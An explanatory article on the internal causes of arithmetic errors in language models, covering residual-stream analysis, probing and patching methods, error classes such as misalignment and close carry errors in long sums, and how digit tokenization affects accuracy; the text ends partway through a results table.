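# Why language models get carries and long numbers wrong: the internal causes of arithmetic errors

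## How a language model writes out a sum

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of general writing and don't build in a circuit for addition, yet given "147 + 255 =" it will usually continue with 402. This ability is uneven. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, on sums of three-digit numbers. The model got 99.2% of them right with two operands (the numbers being added) and 25.9% with five. Long operands also cause errors, even in much larger models.

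### From text to digits

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Some models receive 147 as three tokens, one per digit, while Llama 3 receives it as a single token. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 in the older open model GPT-J and 32 in Llama 3 8B. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position, here the equals sign, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the model picks the token with the highest score. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next one.

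This loop is next-token prediction. A model with one-digit tokens goes through the stack three times to write 402, and it cannot change a digit once it has written it.

Inside the stack, each position keeps a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

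Here h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention part adds, and m_l is what its feed-forward part adds. The vector at a late layer therefore equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added since. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying networks from within. They give this additive structure as the reason transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) are suited to analysis, since one can ask what each part contributed.

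Attention moves information between positions. The vector at the equals sign initially contains no information about 147 or 255, so attention heads, small units that work in parallel within a layer, have to copy it from earlier in the text. They can't read from later positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It can combine the information attention has brought to that position, but it can't bring in more from elsewhere in the text.

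*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J adds two numbers below 100, where the answer is always a single token. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build a representation of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. This three-stage account is a good first approximation, but some heads also help with the later stages, and GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right.

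### Column addition, and the order it wants

Children learn to add long numbers column by column from the right. In the notation below, which follows Baeumel and colleagues, columns are numbered from the right, starting at 0 for the units, so column i is the 10^i place.

- t_i is the column sum: the operands' digits in column i added together, before any carry.
- c_i is the carry that comes into column i from the column on its right. Nothing comes into the units, so c_0 = 0.
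- T_i = t_i + c_i is the column's total.
- s_i = T_i mod 10 is the digit to write down, the remainder when T_i is divided by 10.
- c_(i+1) = floor(T_i / 10) is the carry to the next column on the left, where "floor" means rounding down.

With two operands a carry is always 0 or 1. Three nines make 27, so with three operands it can reach 2, and with four it can reach 3. (Usage varies: Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, call the column sum the "raw sum" and count positions from the left.)

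In the sum 147 + 255, the units digits add to t_0 = 7 + 5 = 12. No carry comes in, so T_0 = 12, which gives s_0 = 2 and a carry c_1 = 1. The tens digits add to t_1 = 4 + 5 = 9, which is too small to produce a carry alone, but the incoming carry raises the total to T_1 = 10, so s_1 = 0 and c_2 = 1. The hundreds digits add to t_2 = 1 + 2 = 3, and the incoming carry makes T_2 = 4, so s_2 = 4 and c_3 = 0. The answer is 402. The carry from the units caused another carry in the tens because the tens digits add to 9, and this is called a cascading carry.

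The model writes the answer to this sum starting with the most significant digit, so it has to produce the 4 first. But the 4 is s_2, which depends on the carry c_2. That carry depends on whether T_1 reaches 10, which depends on the carry out of the units. If 255 were 252, the correct answer would be 399, so changing the last digit of the problem changes the first digit of the answer.

For some sums, looking at one neighbouring column is enough to determine the first digit. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry reaches the hundreds whatever the units are. Baeumel and colleagues argue that models rely on roughly this method, a one-digit lookahead heuristic. It can fail because a carry can travel across any number of columns. If every column between the units and the leading digit of a fifty-digit sum adds up to 9, the first digit of the answer depends on the units.

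A model that answers directly must either work out the relevant carry in one pass through its layers, before it has written any digits, or use a shortcut. Longer tokens change where this problem occurs but don't remove it. Llama 3 writes 402 as one token, so it must work out all three digits and both carries in a single pass. When it adds six-digit numbers, its answer takes two tokens, and the first must already include any carry from the second.

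### Answering directly, writing steps, running code

A model can write out the column sums before it answers, starting with the units, so that each carry becomes text that attention can look up in later passes. The writing then follows the order of the arithmetic. Developers train reasoning models to produce intermediate steps like these before they answer. A model with access to a programming tool can instead write a line of code and copy the result.

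These routes fail in different ways. *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), asked several leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and reply with only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code. That version usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and its errors had little to do with carrying: it either failed to use the tool or miscopied the tool's output.

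The main subject here is direct answering, with no written steps or code, because the network itself then has to do the arithmetic. A reasoning model told to write only the answer may still work in text before it replies. Results from such models are therefore less informative about what happens in a single pass than results from a small model that goes directly from the equals sign to the first digit.

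### Reading the vectors and changing them

A residual-stream vector has thousands of unlabeled entries. To find out whether it contains a carry, researchers commonly start with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read one quantity from the model's vectors. To probe for c_2, for example, they run the model on several thousand sums, record the vector at the equals sign after a chosen layer, and pair each vector with the true carry. They then train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. Baeumel and colleagues did this for the digits of the answer, training a separate linear probe for every digit at every layer, with 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing.

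A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use what the probe found, which could be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with its target.

The risk that a probe computes a quantity itself is greater than usual in arithmetic, because the quantities of interest are functions of one another. If a vector holds t_i and c_i separately, a sufficiently flexible probe can work out s_i from them, whether or not the model ever did. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. It is also a good reason to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, which shows how much of its accuracy comes from its own capacity. If a probe fails, the digit may be absent, or it may be there in a form that the probe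 cannot read.

Wen and colleagues trained probes on vectors from Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. From a single vector, they could recover the column sum, the incoming carry, the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit. Some of the probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed some of these values rather than read them from the vector. Still, the model can write a wrong digit even when a probe can recover the correct one.

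Testing whether a model uses the information in its internal values requires changing those values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a network's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher could save a vector while the model processes 147 + 255, insert it at the same place while the model processes 147 + 252, and see whether the answer changes from 399 to 402. If it does, that vector at that layer contains what distinguishes the two sums, in a form that the rest of the network uses.

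In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) ran a test of this kind on three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B. Up to layer 16, replacing the vector at the last position never made the model give the other sum's answer, while replacing the vectors at all the earlier positions did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 the pattern reversed completely, which shows that the information that determines the answer had reached the last position by then.

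Patching can show where in the network a cause lies, but not how the network computed the information there. Even when patching a component leaves the output unchanged, the model may normally use that component, since networks often hold the same information in several places and another copy can make up for the loss. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also gave tentative evidence that some corruptions put the model into states it would never otherwise enter.

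Steering also changes a vector, but with a direction that the researcher has constructed. Usually, the researcher averages the vectors from cases with some property, subtracts the average from cases without it, and adds a multiple of the difference during a new run. Yan built such directions for individual digits of the answer. To change a sum from 423 to 453, for example, the researcher subtracts a multiple of the "tens digit 2" direction, adds a multiple of the "tens digit 5" direction, and lets the remaining layers run as normal. If the tens digit changes as intended and the other digits stay the same, the directions have a causal effect on the tens digit.

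A direction that steers a digit need not be the model's own general-purpose representation of that digit. Yan derived directions for the tens digit from sums that shared a hundreds digit, and they mostly failed on sums with a different hundreds digit until a suitable rotation adapted them. Steering is commonly uneven outside arithmetic too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes steering whose effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. Even successful steering may work by disturbing several things at once, or by a route that the model does not normally take. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism.

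All of these techniques require access to a model's internal vectors, which in practice limits them to models whose weights are public. The models in the arithmetic studies above have roughly four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Outside researchers can generally study only the written answers of systems such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1.

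## What the errors in long additions look like

The most detailed record of wrong sums is the February 2026 study by Bie and colleagues. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length, 10,000 sums in all. They gave the sums to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model with public weights. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Several other wordings did not improve the results significantly. The study does not state the reasoning settings of GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, so these models may have reasoned before answering.

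The grading was lenient. A program removed the commas from each reply and picked out the run of digits closest to the true sum, measured by edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another). The reply counted as correct if that run matched the sum exactly. For example, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would pass if the true sum were 1234. A reply of "1 234" would fail because the space splits the number, but apart from such cases, the errors are wrong numbers rather than formatting problems.

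### Accuracy by length

Most of the six models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues plot the scores but don't give numbers for each length. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

The decline is uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. This is odd if they add column by column, since every extra column is another chance for error. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) uses this as a test, because the accuracy of a system that really implements the addition algorithm should never rise with length. Some of the unevenness in the Google results must be luck, because with 100 sums per length a score can easily be off by five percentage points. However, GPT-5's scores follow a regular cycle that luck doesn't explain. Gemini Pro is also erratic in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026),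 where a formula relating accuracy to length fits Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but not Pro.

### Newer models

Some tests cover models newer than the six in the Google study, but those that include the strongest models don't measure long addition by itself.

The closest study, from August 2026, is *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format, with operands of ordinary length and with longer ones. On the longer operands, average accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4, from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 92.5% to 63.4% for Gemini 3 on its minimal thinking setting. On its high setting, Gemini 3 dropped only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but it used about 21 times as many tokens. These averages include fractions, comparisons and digit counting, so they don't measure addition alone. Even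 on the minimal setting, Gemini 3's replies averaged 169 tokens, far more than a bare number needs, so the model probably did some of the work in its visible reply instead of answering directly.

The recent figures for addition alone come from older open models. In October 2026, Barman, Naim and Asher tested Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from 2025, in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Answering directly with its thinking mode off, the model got 26% of 35-digit sums and 13% of 50-digit sums right. Asking for a step-by-step calculation lowered the 35-digit score to 14%, while giving the model a digit-by-digit procedure raised it to 39%. But the model mostly did not get its answers from that procedure. Of the 594 correct sums it gave under this prompt, only 28 matched the result of its written steps.

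Smaller models fail at much shorter lengths. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026), Rivadeneira Quintero reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model from 2024, scored 2% or less at every length from 17 to 30 digits. The version with half a billion parameters scored that low from 9 digits on.

The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than those in the Google study. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal comparison of models on multiplication, added results in June 2026 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. All three got 35 out of 35, including five attempts at multiplying two nine-digit numbers, which no model had managed in May 2025. The comparison does not rule out that the models used written or hidden working.

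Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, give more direct evidence about answering without written steps, though neither tests addition. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, it answered questions that chain several facts together far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. No one seems to have published measurements of GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries on long sums without tools, so the February 2026 results are best read as a study of how models of that time fail.

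### Sorting the wrong answers

Bie and colleagues found that most wrong answers fit one of two patterns, misalignment or a close carry error. For each pattern, they defined an exact test that a program could apply to the written digits.

A misalignment error is an answer that would be right, at least at the start, if one operand had slipped sideways. For operands A and B and a shift of s places, the program computes

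offsetsum(A, B, s) = A × 10^max(0, s) + B × 10^max(0, −s)

for every s from −10 to 10 except 0. A positive s adds zeros to the end of A, and a negative s adds them to the end of B. If the first six digits of the model's answer match any of these shifted sums, the program counts a misalignment, unless the answer is just a copy of A or B. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. With s = 1 the shifted sum is 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so any answer that begins 567900 qualifies. The test doesn't require a longer match because models tend to add further mistakes as they go on writing. Six digits are enough to make accidents rare: a random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

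The test for a close carry error uses only the first wrong digit from the left. If that digit is too large by 1 and the column to its right totals 9, the model carried when it should not have. If the digit is too small by 1 and the column to its right totals 10, the model missed a carry. For 10 + 19 = 29, any answer in the thirties is a close carry error, and for 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties is. The total includes the incoming carry, so it is T_i in the earlier notation, not the column sum t_i. For 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column totals 10, not 9, so an answer of 302 is a close carry error.

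Some models also produced what the study calls runaway errors, answers at least 50% longer than the true sum. For a 40-digit sum, that means 60 digits or more. A few answers ran to thousands of digits. A similar failure can occur when a model writes out its steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that the finished version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, often did not stop writing on six-digit sums.

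An answer can meet more than one definition, so the program checked for runaways first, then misalignments, then close carries. The order makes little difference. Across all models, 8,081 answers met only the misalignment definition, 9,347 met only the close carry definition, and 543 met both.

The table shows what share of each model's errors were misalignments or close carries, and the most common shift among its misalignments. All figures are from the February 2026 study.

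| Model | Errors in either class | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | – | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a model goes wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the operands. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, the wrong answers of most models fell into two groups. One group was only a few characters from the correct answer and included many close carries, while the other was far from it and included many misalignments.

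Bie and colleagues describe these errors as explained, but the explanation covers only the written digits. An answer of 302 for 147 + 255 fits a missed carry. The network may never have computed that carry, may have computed it and then failed to use it, or may have held a value so close to the boundary between carrying and not carrying that a little noise changed the result. All three failures produce the same output, so telling them apart requires internal analysis, which is possible for only one of the six models, Gemma 3 27B.

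### Shifts and the length of a token

In all five models with a figure in the table, the most common shift is one full token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which read digits in groups of three, usually shift by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, usually shift by one. (The grouping for Claude and Gemini is inferred from how the companies' token counts change as numbers get longer.) In every model but GPT-5, the shift is nearly always in the same direction, as if the first operand were the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect people's tendency to write the longer number first.

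GPT-5's accuracy is significantly higher when the operands' length is a multiple of three, most visibly for long numbers. OpenAI's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token at the end. A 75-digit number therefore becomes 25 full tokens, while a 76-digit number gets an extra one-digit token, so a token's place value no longer depends only on how many tokens follow it. Both operands in this test always had the same length, so their tokens covered the same columns, and a difference in how the two numbers were split can't be the cause.

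The researchers checked whether other models share the cycle by taking the Fourier transform of each model's misalignment rate against length, which picks out regular periods. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a strong peak at a period of three, while the three models with single-digit tokens showed no such peak.

The models with single-digit tokens misaligned more often overall than those with three-digit tokens, so switching to single digits would not necessarily prevent misalignment. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that long tokens may reduce misalignment, perhaps because there are fewer of them to line up, and that the leftover short token may undo part of the benefit. Comparing these six models can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because they also differ in size and training.

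### Carries that fail independently

Close carry errors tend to leave the rest of the answer nearly intact, which suggests that each one might be a separate accident. Bie and colleagues turned this idea into a model with one parameter. Suppose a sum has n close carries, meaning columns that total 9 or 10, and that the language model gets each of them wrong with the same probability p, regardless of how the others went. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

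(1 − p)^n

If a model has an independent chance p = 0.05 of getting each close carry wrong, it gets all of them right in a sum with n = 15 close carries about 46% of the time. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so n grows with length and accuracy falls even if p stays the same.

The test used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and included only those that the language model got right or failed by a close carry error. For each model, p was set so that the formula reproduced the overall error rate. This guarantees that the formula matches the number of errors, so the test is whether it also predicts where the first error falls. If the carries fail independently, the chance of getting exactly i of them right and then failing is (1 − p)^i × p. A late carry is then no more likely to fail than an early one, given that all the carries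 before it were right.

The observed positions often came close to this prediction, and Gemma 3 27B matched it particularly well. The clearest misfit was at the right-hand end, where several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts. This fits their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits. That carry may be easier to work out because few columns remain to its right, but the study didn't test this. The study also used only one value of n, so its results support independence within sums of one kind but don't show whether p stays constant as the numbers grow.

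The close carry class also mixes two situations that matter for the one-digit lookahead heuristic, the idea that models guess a carry from the next column alone. In random sums, a little over half of close carries have a column whose digits add to exactly 9, so the carry depends on columns further right. In the rest, the column's digits add to 8 or 10, and no further lookahead is needed, because 8 plus an incoming carry is only 9, and 10 produces a carry whatever comes in. A model with no fault other than this heuristic would go wrong only in the first group. The study does not report the two groups separately, so its counts can't show whether models look too few columns ahead or add the columns imprecisely.

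Random sums are a weak test of long cascades. Two random digits add to 9 one time in ten, so only about one 100-digit sum in a thousand contains five such columns in a row. A model can therefore pass a random test even if it can follow a carry across only a limited number of columns. Rivadeneira Quintero built ten such models by having an AI agent write addition circuits directly into the weights of the two small Qwen models. All ten answered every test sum correctly, up to 30 digits, but according to the agent's own reports, they can fail when five to eight columns in a row add to 9.

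## How numbers are cut into tokens, and what that does to a sum

A tokenizer with no special rule for numbers splits them unevenly. The standard method, byte pair encoding (BPE), starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. Common numbers become single tokens, while rarer ones of the same length are split into several. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3's vocabulary, where 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-2 and GPT-J also split numbers unevenly.

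Most later developers set a fixed rule for splitting numbers. PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen give each digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three. OpenAI's recent open-weight models do the same, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Three-digit tokens represent long numbers in fewer tokens, so the same amount of training covers more numbers. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose them for this reason.

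Outsiders may be able to work out the size of a closed model's digit groups but not which end of the number the grouping starts from. Bie and colleagues inferred from token counts that Claude Opus 4.1 uses three-digit groups, but those counts would be the same whether the grouping started from the left or the right.

### Grouping from the left and from the right

Tokenizers with three-digit tokens usually work from the left. The number 12345678 becomes 123|456|78, and 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. Both start with the same two tokens, but the token 123 stands for 12,300,000 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second. In general, the k-th full token of a d-digit number has to be multiplied by

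10^(d − 3k)

so its place value depends on the length of the whole number.

When a model adds these two numbers, tokens in the same position cover different place values. The token 456 covers the ten-thousands to the hundreds in the longer number, but the thousands to the tens in the shorter one. The model can't add the two tokens directly, so it has to separate their digits and regroup them by place value.

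Grouping from the right avoids this. The numbers become 12|345|678 and 1|234|567, and the last token of each covers the last three columns. The model can then treat each token as one large column. The last pair gives 678 + 567 = 1245, which is 245 with 1 to carry. The middle pair gives 345 + 234 + 1 = 580, and the first gives 12 + 1 = 13, which makes 13|580|245. A token's place value still depends on how many tokens follow it, but no longer on their lengths.

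Operands of equal length line up under either scheme, but the answer may not line up with them if digits are grouped from the left. Grouped that way, the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 becomes 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36. The final carry makes the answer one digit longer, so its groups shift by one column relative to the operands. Grouped from the right, the answer is 11|831|536, and its groups still line up with those of the operands.

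Dietz and Klakow (2025) ran into this difficulty in *IGC* when they built a small calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B. The module had to learn to read the digits from the model's vectors after an early layer. One version always put the units digit in the same slot, as in column addition, and training often failed or brought no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The other version always put the leading digit in the same slot, and a fixed program then shifted the number to its proper size. It reached 98 to 99% accuracy on a standard arithmetic test. The fourth digit from the left always belongs to the second token, but the token that holds the fourth digit from the right depends on the number's length. Because the result concerns an added module, it doesn't show how Llama itself handles the problem.

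### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with commas

Singh and Strouse measured the effect of digit grouping on OpenAI's 2023 models. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they could not choose the tokens directly. They inserted a comma every three digits, counting from the right. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so 8,302,080 splits at its commas.

Each operand had seven to nine digits, or three tokens, and the test used ten random sums for each of the nine pairs of lengths. Each prompt included up to eight solved examples in the same format before the question. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas in the numbers and 97.8% with them. Adding commas raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%.

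Spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same positions, so commas probably don't help just because they are a familiar way to write large numbers. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens help by giving the model extra passes through its layers. They added separators that kept the left grouping, and in another test they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change restored the accuracy, and the separators often lowered it.

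They then sorted 1,300 new sums by the length of the answer. When the answer was as long as the longer operand, GPT-3.5 did almost as well with left grouping as with right grouping. When the answer was longer than both operands, as in the example above, its accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these errors, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit was off by one slightly more often than by any other amount, but otherwise it varied widely.

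The fourth digit may be difficult because it comes from one pair of groups but goes into a token that otherwise belongs to the next pair. In 8302080 + 3529456, the first groups add to 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the second groups makes this 1183. The answer's first token is 118, so the 3 goes into the next token, 315, whose other two digits come from the second groups. Singh and Strouse also suspect that the mismatch between the operands' groups and the answer's causes the error, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the model's vectors. They take the regularity of the error as evidence for some systematic procedure, since a model that matched each sum loosely to similar ones from training would presumably make more varied mistakes.

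The remaining errors have a different pattern. With right grouping, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of the 1,300 sums, and in 24 of them a digit was off by one, always the last digit of an output token. With left grouping, it missed 56 of the 900 sums whose answers had not grown longer, and 51 of those errors were off by one in the same position. The last digit of a token receives the carry from the next token, so these errors look like failed carries across a token boundary. They fit the limited lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues reported in 2025 for other models, including Llama 3. Accuracy did not rise or fall with the total number of carries in a sum, but that total includes carries inside a token, which may be easier.

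GPT-3.5 could also regroup the numbers itself. When the solved examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Examples with commas only in the answer helped much less. Evidently the model needed the operands written in matching groups and did not convert them internally in a single pass.

The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was weaker in GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models can partly overcome the disadvantage of left grouping.

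### Regrouping Llama 3 directly

With an open model, researchers can change how a number is split into tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?*, testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Without further training, the model's accuracy was 36.5% when digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right. The text had no commas or other separators, so the improvement must come from the grouping.

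Ten digits is an unfavourable length for left grouping, because each operand ends in a one-digit token. Right grouping helps less over a wider range of lengths. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports that right grouping raised the average addition accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 69.9% to 79.1%. When the answer had more digits than the operands, left grouping was slightly better for operands whose length was a multiple of three. Right grouping was better at lengths one above a multiple of three, and better still at lengths two above. Subtraction, multiplication and division showed no significant difference.

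Both tests used instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Zheng and colleagues found that models without this extra training often produce garbled text when the prompt has unusual tokens, so their results on the same test would be hard to interpret. Published comparisons of left and right grouping seem to include no models newer than 2024, but GPT-5 is more accurate at lengths divisible by three, which suggests that grouping still matters in that newer model.

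Separators don't help by themselves. When Dalton put a vertical bar between all neighbouring digits of the operands, the accuracy of the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct fell from 85.9% to 56.3%. The two conditions used different sums, so part of the gap may be chance, but two earlier training stages of the model also did worse with the bars. The bars break up every group of digits, whereas commas after every third digit from the right line the groups up. Commas also can't regroup the digits for a model that reads them one at a time. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o reads 922,436 as two three-digit tokens with a comma between them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reads six separate digits and a comma.

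### What one output token has to settle

Besides affecting how the model reads the operands, the tokenizer determines how much of the answer the model must produce at once. A model with three-digit tokens must produce all of the answer 402 in a single pass, while a model with single-digit tokens can leave the 0 and the 2 for later passes.

How a number is split into tokens also affects training. At each position, training compares the model's scores for the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, called the loss. If the model writes 403 as one token and only the last digit is wrong, it counts as a wrong token like any other, with no credit for the first two digits. With single-digit tokens, the model makes three predictions, each with its own loss, and the correction applies only to the wrong digit. Random guessing has the same chance of getting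 all three digits right either way, since (1/10)^3 = 1/1000.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this is the main reason tokenization affects arithmetic. Ordinary language models read and write with the same tokenizer, so the effects of input and output tokens are hard to separate. The researchers therefore trained small transformers from scratch, only on addition, and varied the tokens of the operands and the answer independently. The models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, roughly two thousand times fewer than Llama 3 8B. They added numbers of up to three digits, with sums of at most 999. All numbers were written units first, so a model that wrote single digits never had to anticipate a carry.

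The researchers trained 180 models for each of the four combinations, with different settings and random seeds. The table shows the average share of fully correct answers for the five best checkpoints (states of a model saved during training).

| Operand tokens | Answer tokens | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 |
| Single digits | One three-digit token | 0.989 |
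| One three-digit token | Single digits | 0.986 |
| One three-digit token | One three-digit token | 0.853 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how the answer is split into tokens and hardly at all on how the operands are split. Their training curves support this, because at one shared training setting, models with the same answer tokens learned similarly, whatever their operand tokens. The table supports the conclusion less well, because the two mixed combinations score about the same and only the models with three-digit tokens for both the operands and the answer are clearly worse. With enough attempts, a model that reads single digits can learn to write all three digits of the answer in one step.

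The errors of the worst group also don't look like failed carries. These models got the hundreds digit right 96.4% of the time but the units digit only 85.7% of the time, although no carry enters the units. Almost every wrong answer had a wrong units digit. This may be because a model that reads 347 as a single symbol has to learn from examples that the symbol ends in 7, and learns a number's rough size more easily than its last digit.

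The answer's tokens have a clearer effect when the models write the leading digit first, as ordinary language models do. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order and selected the four best checkpoints of each combination. All eight models that wrote single digits answered every test sum correctly, while the eight that wrote a three-digit token scored between 0.870 and 1.000. So at this tiny scale, single digits worked better, even though the models had to anticipate carries.

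### Digits that the loss does not reward

Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to test which digits of the answer a model has computed by the time it reaches the equals sign. Their "minimal computation hypothesis" was that a model computes only what it needs for its next token, because training doesn't directly reward it for computing more.

The models that wrote the units digit first behaved as predicted. When they wrote one digit per token, a linear probe on the last layer could read the units digit, which the model was about to write, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds was close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they wrote all three digits as one token, the probe could read all three by the last layer, although the units were harder to read if the operands were also three-digit tokens. Which digits the probes could read depended on how the answer was split into tokens,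 not on how the operands were split.

When a model writes the units digit of a sum first, that digit depends only on the units column. When it writes the leading digit first, that digit also depends on carries from columns whose digits it will write later. In both orders, the loss at the equals sign depends only on the first digit written. A model that added only the leading column would get the leading digit wrong whenever a carry reached it. If models compute everything that digit depends on, there should be some trace of the later digits at the equals sign.

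The probes did find such traces. In models that read and wrote single digits, probe accuracy for the second digit of the answer rose from 0.11 in the units-first order to 0.29, and for the third from 0.10 to 0.13. In models that read three-digit tokens and wrote single digits, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69 for the second digit and from 0.18 to 0.56 for the third. In both cases the probes read the nearer digit more accurately, as one would expect if the models rely mostly on the next column, which is most likely to decide the carry.

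A model can get every sum right and still score only 0.29, because the probes tested for the second digit. To write the first digit, the model needs only the carry, which is 0 or 1. The experiment shows that some information about later digits is present, but it doesn't measure how well the models anticipate carries.

Baeumel and colleagues use these results to suggest why large models are unreliable with carries. A model learns to look ahead only as a by-product of getting the current digit right, and no part of the loss at that position requires it to look ahead completely. A shortcut that works for most training sums would then leave little error to correct. They suggest this may produce the one-digit lookahead heuristic, but they have not tested it. Their own small models learned to answer three-digit sums perfectly without such a requirement in the loss, so its absence alone does not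 make a model fail.

### From small models to large ones

The experiment with separate operand and answer tokens covers only three-digit sums, so every number fits in one three-digit token. It therefore doesn't test left against right grouping, which differ only for longer numbers. This also explains why its results seem to conflict with those from GPT-3.5, where regrouping the answer alone helped much less than regrouping the operands as well. On long numbers, the model has to match up groups as well as produce them.

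Singh and Strouse had called for a test that trains the same model on the same general text with numbers tokenized in different ways. Hugging Face came close to this by training models of about 1.45 billion parameters with different tokenizers, from scratch, on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The table shows their average accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, including decimals.

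| Digits | BPE | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
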